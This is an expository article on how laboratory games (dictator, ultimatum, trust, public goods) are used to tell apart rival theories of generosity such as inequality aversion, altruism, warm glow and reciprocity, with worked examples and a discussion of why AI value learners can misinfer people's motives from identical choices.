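# Choosing among rival explanations of human generosity: what experiments can tell apart, and what it means for AI that learns human values

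## Why one generous act fits several explanations

Social preferences depend on other people's payoffs, intentions or beliefs as well as one's own payoff. Economists and psychologists study them mostly through small experiments in which strangers divide real money. A wish for more money cannot explain why someone in such an experiment gives money away or pays to punish a stingy partner. The actual motive is harder to establish, because people may give the same amount whether they dislike having more than others, care how the other person fares, enjoy giving, or want to look generous.

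The question matters in practice for value learners, which are AI systems that infer what people want from their behaviour or feedback and act on the result. Wants are not visible, so the designers must assume a model of how wants lead to choices. The system then searches for the wants that best fit the recorded choices. If the model includes the wrong motive, the system may fit those choices very well and still go on to act in ways the person would have refused.

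### The four games

Most of the evidence comes from four games. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. A dictator who wanted only money would keep it all. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) puts the typical average gift at between 10 and 25 percent of the sum, and says the most common choices are to give nothing or half. These averages should be compared carefully because experimenters call several different procedures the dictator game. Sometimes half the participants are dictators, sometimes everyone gives and receives at once, and sometimes everyone decides but the experimenter carries out only half of the decisions. Grech and colleagues found that giving depends on the procedure.

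The ultimatum game adds a veto. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept even a single cent. Across hundreds of experiments, most proposers offer 40 to 50 percent of the sum, and responders reject offers below 20 percent about half the time.

In the trust game, both players start with the same amount, say $10. The first sends some of it, the experimenter triples what was sent, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player sends everything, the second holds $40 and can return $20, which leaves both with twice what they started with. A selfish second player would return nothing, and a first player who foresaw this would send nothing. In developed countries, first players send about half on average and get roughly the same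 amount back. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent varies with details such as whether the partner is simulated.

In the public goods game, each member of a group chooses how much money to pay into a common pot. Suppose four people have $10 each, and the experimenter doubles the pot and shares it equally among them. Each dollar paid in returns only 50 cents to the player who paid it, so a selfish player pays nothing, although all four would finish with $20 if everyone paid in everything. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, reviewed experiments of this kind in which most players were paying in almost nothing by the end. When players could spend money to punish one another, roughly 80 percent paid in the full amount.

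### How several theories came to fit the same results

Experimental economists did not expect this. In the 1950s Vernon Smith had found that traders in laboratory markets quickly reach the competitive equilibrium, the outcome predicted for purely selfish traders. Hundreds of later experiments produced the same result, and economists took them as support for the assumption of selfishness. They became less confident in the 1980s, when they began to study bargaining between two people, especially with the ultimatum game that Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982.

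Self-interest could still explain generous offers if proposers feared rejection. Forsythe and colleagues tested this in 1994 by removing the veto, which turns the ultimatum game into a dictator game. The most common offer fell from half to nothing, so fear of rejection explained a good deal, but many dictators still gave something and a cluster still split the money equally. Another possible explanation is that the sums were too small for anyone to bother being selfish. Cooper and Kagel (2013), in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, describe an experiment in Slovakia in which Slonim and Roth raised the stakes many times over. Average offers in the ultimatum game fell only slightly, from 45 percent to 43 percent.

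The alternative was to change the account of what people want. Economists express this account as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The numbers need not measure pleasure or track money. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021) explains that a player who gives up money to help someone else can still be rational in the technical sense, as long as the player ranks outcomes consistently and acts on that ranking.

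Several new utility functions appeared within about ten years. In 1989 Ochs and Roth noticed that 81 percent of counter-offers would give the player making them less than the offer that player had just rejected, and they suggested that players disliked unfairness itself. Bolton put this idea into a utility function in 1991. In 1993 Rabin instead made utility depend on beliefs about whether the other player means to be kind. Fehr and Schmidt in 1999, and Bolton and Ockenfels in 2000, returned to dislike of unequal payoffs and tried to explain behavior in many games with one function.

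Cooper and Kagel observe that experiments normally test an existing theory, whereas these theories were developed to explain experimental results. *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) lists the anomalies that such models have been used to explain, which come from all four games: rejected offers, gifts by dictators, payments into the pot, and money sent and returned. Theories built to fit the same anomalies will tend to agree about those anomalies, so their agreement is weak evidence for any one of them.

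The new theories also explain the results of Smith's market experiments. In a competitive market, a trader who dislikes unequal gains cannot prevent them by refusing a trade, because someone else will take it. Fair-minded and selfish traders therefore behave alike, so the experiments gave no reason to favour self-interest over its rivals.

### Observational equivalence and identification

Two theories are observationally equivalent when they predict the same choices in every situation observed so far. Data identify a theory, or the value of a parameter, when no other theory or value fits them. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines this precisely by assuming we know everything that unlimited data of the available kind could show. The data identify a parameter if only one value is compatible with that knowledge. This makes a lack of identification a different problem from a small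 sample. If two theories both predict an equal split of $10, a million more equal splits will not help to choose between them.

The textbook case is supply and demand. Figures for pig iron once seemed to show buyers wanting more of it as the price rose. Philip Wright pointed out in 1915 that demand had been shifting, so the figures traced the supply curve. Measuring the slope of supply requires something that shifts demand but not supply, such as buyers' income. Let *a* be the slope of supply, *b* the slope of demand and *c* the effect of income on demand. One more unit of income then changes the quantity by *ac*/(*a* − *b*) and the price by *c*/(*a* − *b*). Dividing the first by the second gives *a*. If income has no effect on demand, *c* is zero, so neither quantity nor price responds to income and the slope stays unknown.

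An experimenter who studies generosity needs a similar change, one that people with one motive would respond to and people with another would not. The pig iron calculation also assumes that income does not affect supply, which the price figures cannot confirm. Lewbel argues more generally that identification always requires a model, even in a purely experimental setting.

### One equal split, four theories

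Take a dictator who splits $10 equally with a stranger. Write *g* for the gift, so that the dictator keeps 10 − *g*.

Under inequality aversion, suppose each dollar of lead over the stranger bothers the dictator as much as losing 60 cents. After a gift of *g* dollars, the lead is 10 − 2*g*, and utility is (10 − *g*) − 0.6(10 − 2*g*), which simplifies to 4 + 0.2*g*. Giving one more dollar costs a dollar but shrinks the lead by two, which is worth $1.20, so the dictator keeps giving until both have $5. Giving more would leave the dictator behind, which the dictator also dislikes.

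A pure altruist cares about what the recipient ends up with. Suppose this person chooses the gift *g* that maximises ln(10 − *g*) + ln(*g*). The natural logarithm, ln, makes each additional dollar count for less than the one before. At the best gift, a further dollar would be worth the same to either person, so 1/(10 − *g*) = 1/*g*, and the gift is again $5.

Warm glow is satisfaction from one's own act of giving, regardless of what the recipient ends up with. A person with this motive puts the same weight on the logarithm of the gift and maximises ln(10 − *g*) + ln(*g*). The altruist's formula is identical, but here *g* stands for the act of giving rather than the stranger's wealth. Image concern is the wish to appear generous. A simple version is a rule to give half if others can see the choice and nothing if they cannot.

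Now change the situation in three ways, one at a time.

In variation A the stranger already has $5. The dictator's lead becomes (10 − *g*) − (5 + *g*) = 5 − 2*g*, which reaches zero at a gift of $2.50, when both people have $7.50. The pure altruist also gives $2.50, because ln(10 − *g*) + ln(5 + *g*) is largest when 10 − *g* = 5 + *g*. The warm-glow formula doesn't include the stranger's starting money, so it still predicts a gift of $5. Image concern also predicts $5, since an observer still sees the dictator hand over half of the $10.

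In variation B, nobody will ever learn that there was a choice. The amounts of money are the same, so the first three theories still predict $5, but image concern predicts $0.

In variation C the experimenter triples each dollar given. The giver's lead is now (10 − *g*) − 3*g* = 10 − 4*g*, which reaches zero at a gift of $2.50, again leaving each person with $7.50. The pure altruist gives $5, because ln(3*g*) equals ln(*g*) plus a constant, which does not change the best choice. The stranger then receives $15. Warm glow and image concern also predict a gift of $5.

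| Situation | Inequality aversion | Pure altruism | Warm glow | Image concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: $10 to divide, stranger has nothing | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| A: stranger already has $5 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $5 | $5 |
| B: nobody will learn there was a choice | $5 | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| C: each dollar given becomes three | $2.50 | $5 | $5 | $5 |

Separating all four theories takes all three variations in the table, since no one or two of them are enough. Making the three changes at once would give four different predictions ($1.25, about $4.17, $5 and nothing), but a real person might well give $3, and the experimenter would have little idea why. Many other changes would not help separate the theories. Raising the sum from $10 to $100, for example, leaves every theory predicting half, so experiments with high stakes can answer a sceptic about generosity without separating these four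 explanations of it.

The same difficulty arises within a single theory. Any weight on being ahead between 0.5 and 1 predicts a gift of $5 in the original game, so we can't tell from an equal split whether the weight is 0.6 or 0.9. Variation C helps a little because each dollar given closes four dollars of the gap, which makes giving worthwhile for anyone with a weight above 0.25. A person with a weight of 0.4 would give nothing in the original game and $2.50 in variation C.

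Real dictators behave less neatly than these four. The weight of 0.6 comes from the 1999 paper, which assigned it to 40 percent of people. Nunnari and Pozzi pooled the estimates from 26 later articles and got an average of 0.29, which is low enough to predict no gift in the original game. The formula also allows only two gifts in that game, nothing or half, but about 60 percent of the dictators in Forsythe's experiment gave an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged in 1999 that the data refute this prediction, and proposed a curved version in which each additional dollar of advantage over the other player bothers the dictator more than the last. This version can explain the gifts in between, but because it can produce any gift from nothing to half, it is also harder to tell from its rivals. Fehr and Schmidt also noted that their weights might reflect a response to other people's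 intentions, since someone who punishes bad intentions will often act as if they objected to the unequal outcome. Even an exact measurement of the weight would not show whether a person was responding to intentions or outcomes.

### Why a perfect record is not enough for a value learner

Suppose a value learner has watched this person split $10 equally a hundred times and now manages the person's donations. All four theories fit the record without error. Machine learning models are usually tested by hiding part of the data and checking how well the model predicts it, but the hidden cases here are also equal splits of $10, so all four theories predict them correctly.

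This does no harm to someone who only wants to forecast the next split of $10. But the value learner will soon meet cases where another donor makes a grant to the recipient (variation A) or an employer adds two dollars to every dollar given (variation C). If the system has concluded that the person gives for warm glow, when the person is in fact averse to inequality, then under variation A it gives away $5 where the person would have given $2.50. The recipient finishes with $10 and the person with $5, although the person's aim was equality. The system could not have detected this error from the hundred earlier choices, or from another hundred of the same kind.

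Handing the decision to a machine may itself change the situation. People get a warm glow from their own act of giving, and they look generous only if others see them choose. Someone who gives for either reason might not want a system to make the gift, even one that had always predicted the amount correctly.

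## Choosing payoffs on which theories of fair shares disagree

Inequality aversion and pure altruism are both theories in which only final payoffs matter. Theories of this kind differ on which payoffs people prefer, so an experimenter can test them against each other just by choosing amounts of money for which they predict different choices.

### The formulas

Call the person who chooses *i*. Write *x*ᵢ for that person's payoff and *x*ⱼ for the payoff of any other member *j* of a group of *n* people. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, the chooser's utility is

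*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − [α/(*n* − 1)] Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − [β/(*n* − 1)] Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over everyone else in the group. The term with α adds up how far others are ahead of the chooser, and the term with β adds up how far they are behind. So α measures how much the chooser dislikes having less than others, and β measures how much the chooser dislikes having more. (The weight of 0.6 in the earlier dictator example was a value of β.) Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β is at least zero and less than one.

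Bolton and Ockenfels call their theory ERC, for equity, reciprocity and competition. Utility is *v*(*x*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ), where *x*ᵢ is the chooser's payoff and *s*ᵢ is the chooser's share of all the money in a group of *n* people. They leave the exact formula open and require only that, at a given share, more money never makes the chooser worse off and that, for any given payoff, utility is highest when the share is exactly 1/*n*. The chooser therefore compares their payoff only with the group average. Someone who earns the average is content even if half of the others are rich and half are poor.

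In 2002 Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, proposed that people want to raise the total and are especially keen to help whoever has least. Their formula, leaving out reciprocity, is

*U*ᵢ = (1 − γ)*x*ᵢ + γ[δ × (lowest payoff) + (1 − δ) × (total payoff)]

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to the group rather than to themselves, and δ divides that weight between concern for the lowest payoff (maximin) and concern for the total payoff (efficiency).

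For two people, A and B, Charness and Rabin use a simpler version. If B has more than A, B's utility is (1 − ρ)*x*_B + ρ*x*_A. If B has less, it is (1 − σ)*x*_B + σ*x*_A. The weight B puts on A's money is therefore ρ when B is ahead and σ when B is behind. Fehr and Schmidt's theory fits the same formula, with ρ = β and σ = −α. The two theories agree that people who are ahead put some positive weight on the other person's money. They disagree about people who are behind, who would like the other person to have less according to Fehr and Schmidt, and more according to Charness and Rabin.

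Andreoni and Miller, also in 2002, used a form that economists had long applied to ordinary goods. A version of it for a chooser with payoff *m* and another person with payoff *y* is

*U* = (*m*ʳ + θ*y*ʳ)/*r*

where θ is the weight on the other person and *r*, which is below 1 and not zero, controls how fast an extra dollar loses value as someone gets richer. Economists call this a constant-elasticity form, because a one percent change in the price of giving always changes the ratio of *y* to *m* by about the same percentage. With equal weights, a value of *r* close to 1 makes the chooser care about the total. As *r* approaches zero the formula ranks outcomes as the logarithms of the earlier altruist did, and when *r* is very negative almost nothing matters except the smaller of the two payoffs.

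### Why dividing a fixed sum is not enough

When a dictator divides $10, the total is $10 however it is split, so a concern for efficiency can't favor one split over another. Few dictators give more than half, so nearly all the choices come from people who are ahead, and the theories agree about that case. An experimenter who estimates β from these choices has also estimated ρ, but has learned nothing about σ.

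With a fixed sum, the experimenter also can't tell how fast an extra dollar loses value. In the constant-elasticity form, a dictator gives until *y*/*m* equals θ raised to the power 1/(1 − *r*). A gift of $2.50 out of $10 makes this ratio one third. That gift fits people with *r* = 0.5 and θ ≈ 0.58, with *r* near zero and θ = 1/3, and with *r* = −1 and θ = 1/9. If the experimenter triples each dollar given, these people give $5, $2.50 and about $1.60, respectively.

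Andreoni and Miller varied the price of giving and the money available in this way. Cox and Sadiraj (2010), in *Direct Tests of Individual Preferences for Efficiency and Equity*, report that 98 percent of these subjects chose consistently, meaning that a single utility function could explain all of a person's choices. That function could differ from person to person, and the test does not identify it. But many subjects gave money to someone who was already getting more than they were, which Charness and Rabin point out is the opposite of inequality aversion.

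### Two people, with the giver behind

Charness and Rabin ran 29 games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In seven of the games, one person, B, simply chose between two pairs of payoffs. The table shows these choices, with A's payoff first. The third column gives the condition under which the two-person formula predicts the second option. A hundred units were worth about 70 cents in Barcelona and a dollar in Berkeley.

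| First option | Second option | B prefers the second if | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 | 750, 400 | σ > 0 | 69% |
| 400, 400 | 750, 375 | σ > 1/15 | 48% in Barcelona, 50% in Berkeley |
| 800, 200 | 0, 0 | σ < −1/3 | 0% |
| 200, 700 | 600, 600 | ρ > 1/5 | 73% |
| 0, 800 | 400, 400 | ρ > 1/2 | 22% |
| 300, 600 | 700, 500 | 3ρ + 2σ > 1 | 33% |

In the second row, B chooses between equal payoffs of 400 and an option that gives B 375 and the other person 750. The equal payoffs are worth 400 to B whatever the weights. The unequal option leaves B behind, so it is worth (1 − σ) × 375 + σ × 750 = 375 + 375σ, which is more than 400 when σ is above 25/375, or one fifteenth. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory σ is never positive, so nobody should choose the unequal option. ERC also rules it out, because it reduces both B's payoff and B's share. About half of the participants chose it. Maximin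 concern cannot be the reason, because the lowest payoff falls from 400 to 375, but the total rises from 800 to 1,125.

The first row is the best evidence for inequality aversion. B could have given A another 350 at no cost, and 31 percent of the Bs refused. Some of them may have wanted to do better than A rather than to be equal. The objection to A getting more was also weak. In the third row, anyone with α above one third should have preferred that both get nothing, and none of the 36 participants did. Responders in ultimatum games do reject offers like this one, which Fehr and Schmidt's theory explains by a large α. The difference might be that in an ultimatum game somebody has made the unfair offer. But even when A had passed up an equal split to put B in this position, only about a tenth of the Bs destroyed the money, so Charness and Rabin are cautious about this explanation.

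The rows about helping show the same unwillingness to fall behind. When giving up 100 to give A 400 led to equal payoffs, 73 percent did it. When it left B with less than A, only 33 percent did. Both theories predict a drop, because both make σ smaller than ρ. But Fehr and Schmidt's version predicts that nobody will make the sacrifice in the second case, because α is at least as large as β, so 3β − 2α cannot exceed β, which is less than one.

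Over the seven games, social-welfare preferences (ρ larger than σ, both positive) are consistent with 97 percent of the choices and inequality aversion with 75 percent. Both figures are inflated, because in many of the games a theory's permitted weights allow either option, so the theory cannot be wrong. Charness and Rabin also did a second count, using only the choices for which a theory allowed a single answer. Social-welfare preferences predicted 54 of 62 of these choices correctly, and inequality aversion 49 of 106, slightly worse than chance.

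### Adding a third person

With two people, the chooser's own money usually has to change for the choice to be informative, so selfishness can affect the result. In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004), Engelmann and Strobel addressed this problem by adding a third person. The chooser decides how much the other two receive and, in most of the games, gets the same amount whichever allocation they pick. The participants were 586 students in introductory economics lectures in Berlin. Each chose one of three allocations on a decision sheet, and in the main games learned only afterwards whether that choice would count.

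In game N, the chooser always gets 8 German marks (about $4), while one other person gets more and another gets less. I set both α and β to 0.6 to compute the Fehr and Schmidt utilities in the table.

| Allocation | Richer person | Chooser | Poorer person | Fehr–Schmidt utility | Chooser's share | Total | Lowest payoff | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 | 5 | 4.7 | 28% | 29 | 5 | 70% |
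| B | 13 | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 33% | 24 | 3 | 27% |
| C | 10 | 8 | 1 | 5.3 | 42% | 19 | 1 | 3% |

In allocation A, the richer person has 8 marks more than the chooser and the poorer one has 3 fewer, so the chooser's Fehr and Schmidt utility is 8 − 0.3 × 8 − 0.3 × 3 = 4.7. Moving from A to C narrows the gap with the richer person by 6 marks and widens the gap with the poorer one by 4, so a Fehr and Schmidt chooser prefers C to A. ERC predicts B, where the chooser has exactly a third of the money. Efficiency and maximin concerns both predict A, as does any version of the constant-elasticity form with a positive θ, because both of the other people get more under A. Of 30 students, 21 chose A, 8 chose B and one chose C.

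This result counts against Fehr and Schmidt's formula, though a looser version is consistent with it. The formula predicts A if β is more than one and a half times α, but that requires dropping the assumption that people mind being behind at least as much as they mind being ahead.

Other games in the series separate efficiency from maximin, which game N does not. In game R the chooser is the richest, with 12 marks, and the other two get 11 and 2, 8 and 3, or 5 and 4. Both theories of inequality aversion predict 11 and 2, because it puts the chooser closest to the others on average. This option also has the largest total. Only 27 percent chose it, while 53 percent chose 5 and 4, which is best for the poorest person. In game P the chooser is the poorest, with 4 marks, and the others get 14 and 5, 11 and 6, or 8 and 7. The chooser's 4 is the lowest payoff in every option, so maximin concern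 cannot affect the choice. Inequality aversion predicts 8 and 7, which a third of the students chose, while 60 percent chose 14 and 5, which has the largest total.

To test whether people choose the larger total only when it costs them nothing, Engelmann and Strobel ran a version of game N in which the chooser got 7 marks under A and 9 under C. In this version, 77 percent still chose A.

They then pooled the games and estimated how much each motive changed the odds of choosing an allocation. An extra mark for the worst-off person raised the odds by 49 percent and an extra mark in total by 23 percent, while the Fehr and Schmidt terms had no significant effect. When they left the lowest payoff out of the estimate, a combined measure of inequality became highly significant. They concluded that Fehr and Schmidt's theory had done well in some of the games only because it predicted the same allocation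 as maximin concern.

The regression is weaker evidence than the games. In any group of three, the amount by which others are ahead of the chooser, minus the amount by which others are behind, equals the total minus three times the chooser's payoff. (For allocation A in game N, 8 − 3 = 29 − 24.) So in a linear formula, a taste for larger totals amounts to disliking being ahead and *liking* being behind. No regression can estimate all of these effects separately, a problem called a failure of identification, so the analyst has to drop one. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) report in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* that when the economist Mathias Erlei dropped the term for being ahead, the total had no significant effect. When he dropped the total instead, the term for being behind became highly significant.

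### Ordinary convex preferences

Cox and Sadiraj doubted both sides and designed three experiments, each to test the defining feature of one theory. Neither the other participants nor the experimenters could tell who had made which choice.

Their test of inequality aversion gave both people $15, counting a $5 fee for attending. The dictator could send up to $10, and the experimenters tripled whatever the dictator sent. The two start out equal and every dollar sent puts the dictator further behind, so an inequality-averse dictator would send nothing. But 19 of 30 dictators sent something. The average was $3.60, which left the dictator with $11.40 and the other person with $25.80. The 11 who sent nothing might have been selfish, so inequality aversion is not needed to explain anyone's choice in this experiment.

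To test efficiency, a dictator with a fixed $15 chose what three other people would receive: $5, $7 and $38; $5, $11 and $11; or $5, $20 and $20. The lowest payoff is $5 in every option, so Charness and Rabin's formula predicts the first option, which has the largest total. Only 5 of 33 dictators chose it, and 70 percent chose $5, $20 and $20. To test maximin, the options were $5, $20 and $20; $8, $17 and $20; or $9, $10 and $26. The total is the same in every option, so the formula predicts the last one, which gives the poorest person the most. Only 2 of 32 dictators chose it, and 88 percent chose $8, $17 and $20.

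Cox and Sadiraj explain these results with convex preferences, a standard assumption about ordinary goods. Roughly, people prefer mixtures to extremes because a dollar matters less the more someone already has. The logarithmic altruist from the earlier dictator example is a simple case. If this person puts a weight of 0.75 on the logarithm of each other person's payoff, the best gift in the first experiment is close to $3.60, the actual average. In the other two experiments, the altruist picks the option with the largest product of the recipients' payoffs, which is also the option that most people chose. The products are 1,330, 605 and 2,000 in the efficiency test, and 2,000, 2,720 and 2,340 in the maximin test.

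Fehr and Schmidt's theory also predicts the popular choice in the maximin test. That 88 percent of people made this choice is only weak support for inequality aversion, because an altruist with no objection to inequality as such would make it too. Altruism also predicts the popular choice in the other two experiments, where Fehr and Schmidt's theory fails.

The results count more against Charness and Rabin's exact formula than against efficiency and maximin as motives. Most dictators in the efficiency test passed up a total of $65, but they chose $60 over $42. In the maximin test, most gave the poorest person $8 rather than $9, when the extra dollar would have cost someone else $7. These people may well care about the total and about the poorest person without ignoring everyone in between. The logarithmic altruist doesn't explain everything either. In Engelmann and Strobel's game R, the products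 are 22, 24 and 20, so this altruist picks the middle allocation, which only 6 of 30 students chose.

### Economics students and everyone else

Engelmann and Strobel's subjects studied economics, and Fehr and colleagues suspected that this explained their taste for large totals. Economics students learn in their first semester that efficiency is desirable, and people who like efficiency may be more inclined to study economics. Fehr and colleagues reran game P, and a similar game called Ey, with several groups in Munich and Zurich. Their 2005 paper is the working version of a comment that the *American Economic Review* published in 2006. Their results for game P are shown below with Engelmann and Strobel's.

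| Group | Largest total | Middle option | Most equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students, Berlin (original) | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| Economics students, Munich | 58% | 15% | 28% |
| Economics students, Zurich | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| Other students, Munich | 25% | 20% | 54% |
| Other students, Zurich | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| Law and medical students and bank employees, Zurich | 33% | 15% | 52% |

The economists' pattern of choices was nearly the reverse of the non-economists'. Across all the new data, economists were about 25 percentage points less likely to choose the most equal allocation. Women were about 10 points more likely to choose it than men, and political views made almost no difference. Fehr and Schmidt's earlier reply, *The Role of Equality, Efficiency, and Rawlsian Motives in Social Preferences*, found the same preference for equality among academics from various disciplines and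 among senior citizens.

So the claim that efficiency beats equality does not hold for people in general. It is less clear that inequality aversion explains why people chose the more equal allocations. Fehr and colleagues call game P a clean test because the chooser is always the poorest, so maximin concern cannot affect the choice. But a chooser might care about the poorer of the *other* two, who gets 5, 6 or 7 marks depending on the allocation, and would then also choose the most equal one. A constant-elasticity altruist with *r* = −3 does that. Fehr and colleagues' formula also predicts that people in game N would take money from a poor person in order to take more from a rich one. They did not show that non-economists would do this, since they reran only P and Ey.

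Bolton and Ockenfels published a separate comment in 2006, defending the importance of equality with evidence from voting experiments. Engelmann and Strobel replied in the same issue. In *Preferences over Income Distributions* (2007), they took a more qualified position than in 2004, concluding that people differ greatly and that the strength of each motive depends on a variety of factors.

Later evidence suggests the problem goes beyond economics students. Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024), in *Social Preferences Across Subject Pools*, gave the same twelve decisions to 815 adults, representative of the Swiss population in age, gender and region, and to 65 students in Zurich. In some decisions people could pay to raise another person's payoff, and in others they could pay to lower it. Decisions of the second kind show whether σ is negative, but a dictator game doesn't include them.

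Statistical clustering of people by the similarity of their choices put 51 percent of the general sample in an inequality-averse group. These people mostly equalised payoffs, even when that meant paying to reduce the payoff of someone who was ahead. Another 34 percent were altruistic, helping those who had less but not paying to harm those who had more, and 15 percent were mostly selfish. Among the students, about 55 percent were selfish and 41 percent altruistic, and no inequality-averse group appeared. A value learner that started from the student results would have the wrong sign of σ for perhaps half of Swiss adults, and might make gifts on their behalf that they would have paid to prevent.

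The finding came from only 65 students and could have been due to chance, so Epper and colleagues looked at nine other data sets. In the five student data sets, between 7 and 12 percent of people were inequality averse. In the four general-population data sets, the share was 23 percent in Denmark, 42 percent in the United States and roughly 65 percent in Germany. Age accounts for much of the gap between students and the general population. In the Swiss sample, being 50 years older was associated with an increase of about 0.75 in α and 0.7 in β. Students were also less averse to inequality than other people their age. Income made no clear difference.

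The design of the tests may have affected the size of these shares. In the Swiss experiment the equal split was always the midpoint of seven options, so anyone who favours middle options would look inequality averse. The other nine data sets come from a test that avoids this by offering two options at a time, but one of the two is always the same equal split, which may draw attention to equality. Neither feature explains why students and the public differ so much when they face the same test. The Swiss students took part in a laboratory and the public took part online, but Epper and colleagues think it very unlikely that such differences in procedure account for the result.

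Maximin concern also has some support outside the lecture hall. In *Distributional preferences in larger groups*, Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli (2018) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose between income distributions that resembled American ones, each covering seven or nine people. The choices were consistent with maximin preferences, although the incomes were hypothetical.

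Even for one group of people, the weights may not carry over from one game to another. Fehr and colleagues had some economics students play an ultimatum game before games Ey and P. The share choosing the largest total then fell by 25 percentage points in Ey and by 15 in P, although the payoffs on offer were the same. Fehr and colleagues suggest that bargaining led the students to see one another as opponents. A theory in which only final payoffs matter cannot explain such an effect.

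## Removing intentions and shifting beliefs

A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 in an ultimatum game gives up $2 and costs the proposer $8. Inequality aversion can explain this if α is above one third. Reciprocity, a willingness to pay to reward kind acts and punish unkind ones, explains it equally well, because the proposer could have offered more. Changing the size of the offer doesn't separate the two explanations, since every low offer is both unequal and deliberate. Experimenters have instead kept the payoffs the same and changed what the responder can believe about the proposer.

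### How utility can depend on beliefs

In ordinary game theory, a player's utility depends on outcomes. In 1989 Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti developed psychological game theory, in which utility can also depend on what players believe. A theory of reciprocity needs this because how kind an act is depends on what the person doing it expected to happen next. To judge how kind a proposer was, a responder has to form a belief about what the proposer believed.

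Rabin built the first such theory of reciprocity in 1993. He measured how kindly one player treats another by

kindness = (*x* − *x*_fair) / (*x*_high − *x*_low)

where *x* is the payoff that the second player gets, and *x*_high and *x*_low are the most and the least that the first player could have given. The fair payoff, *x*_fair, is the midpoint between the two, leaving out any option that is worse for both players. If there was only one possible payoff, kindness is zero. A responder's utility is money plus *k*(1 + *f*), where *k* is the proposer's kindness to the responder and *f* is the responder's kindness in return. When *k* is negative, the responder gains by making *f* as low as possible.

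Suppose a proposer with $10 can offer either $2 or $5, offers $2, and expects the responder to accept. The midpoint of the two possible offers is $3.50, so the proposer's kindness is (2 − 3.5)/(5 − 2) = −0.5. If the only other option had been to offer nothing, the midpoint would be $1 and the kindness of the same $2 offer would be (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = +0.5.

In the first case, accepting is the only efficient reply, so it counts as neutral (*f* = 0), while rejecting has a kindness of −1. Accepting is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and rejecting is worth 0, so the responder accepts. But if we count the money in units of ten dollars, accepting is worth 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the responder rejects. This dependence on the unit of money is a serious defect. Fehr and Schmidt also point out that kindness in this formula always lies between −1 and 0.5, so it matters less as the stakes rise.

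Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger published a version in 2004 for games in which players move one after another and revise their beliefs as they go. They measure kindness in money, as *x* − *x*_fair, so it does not fade as the stakes grow. Both theories usually have several equilibria, so it is hard to say in advance what either predicts. For example, two players who each expect hostility can both turn out to be right, and so can two who each expect kindness.

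*A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) combines reciprocity with inequality aversion. The kindness of an offer is the responder's payoff minus the proposer's, multiplied by an intention factor. This factor is 1 if the proposer could reasonably have done otherwise. If not, it is ε, a constant between 0 and 1 that varies from person to person. Someone with ε = 1 cares only about the outcome, and someone with ε = 0 cares only about deliberate acts. Another personal constant, ρ, measures how strongly someone wants to reciprocate. If the sum of money is counted as 1, a responder offered 20 percent accepts with probability 5/(12ρ) if the proposer chose the offer, and 5/(12ερ) if the offer was set at random. For ρ = 1 and ε = 0.5, these probabilities are 42 and 83 percent.

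Levine proposed in 1998 that players care instead about the other person's character, and want to help altruistic people and hurt spiteful ones. A low offer matters because it reveals what kind of person made it. This theory works with ordinary game theory because it needs no beliefs about beliefs.

Theories about payoffs are still needed, because pure reciprocity can't explain why people give in the dictator game. The recipient has done nothing, kind or unkind, for the dictator to respond to.

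### The same offer with different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether responders consider what else the proposer could have done. They used four ultimatum games over 10 points. In each, the proposer could offer 8/2 (8 points for the proposer and 2 for the responder), and only the other option changed between games. If only payoffs matter, responders should reject 8/2 equally often in every game.

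The table compares their results with the kindness of the 8/2 offer under each theory, assuming the proposer expected the responder to accept.

| The proposer's other option | Rabin | Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger | Falk and Fischbacher | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −6 | 44% |
| 2/8 | −0.5 | −3 | −6ε | 27% |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | 0 | 0 | −6ε | 18% |
| 10/0 | +0.5 | +1 | −6ε | 9% |

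The rejection rate fell from 44 to 9 percent although the payoffs from accepting and rejecting stayed the same. No theory based only on payoffs can explain this drop, whatever weights it gives them. Brandts and Solà found a similar effect in 2001.

The results also fit poorly with theories of pure reciprocity. Nearly a fifth of responders rejected an offer that the proposer had no choice about, and some rejected 8/2 when it was the kinder option. By Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure, 8/2 is most unkind when the alternative is 2/8, because 2/8 would have given the responder the most. But responders rejected 8/2 less often in that game than when the alternative was 5/5, apparently because they did not expect proposers to put themselves so far behind. The theory could still fit if the players held other beliefs, but the experiment did not measure beliefs. Falk and Fischbacher's version correctly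 predicts the most rejections when the alternative is 5/5, but it treats the other three games alike, even though their rejection rates ranged from 9 to 27 percent.

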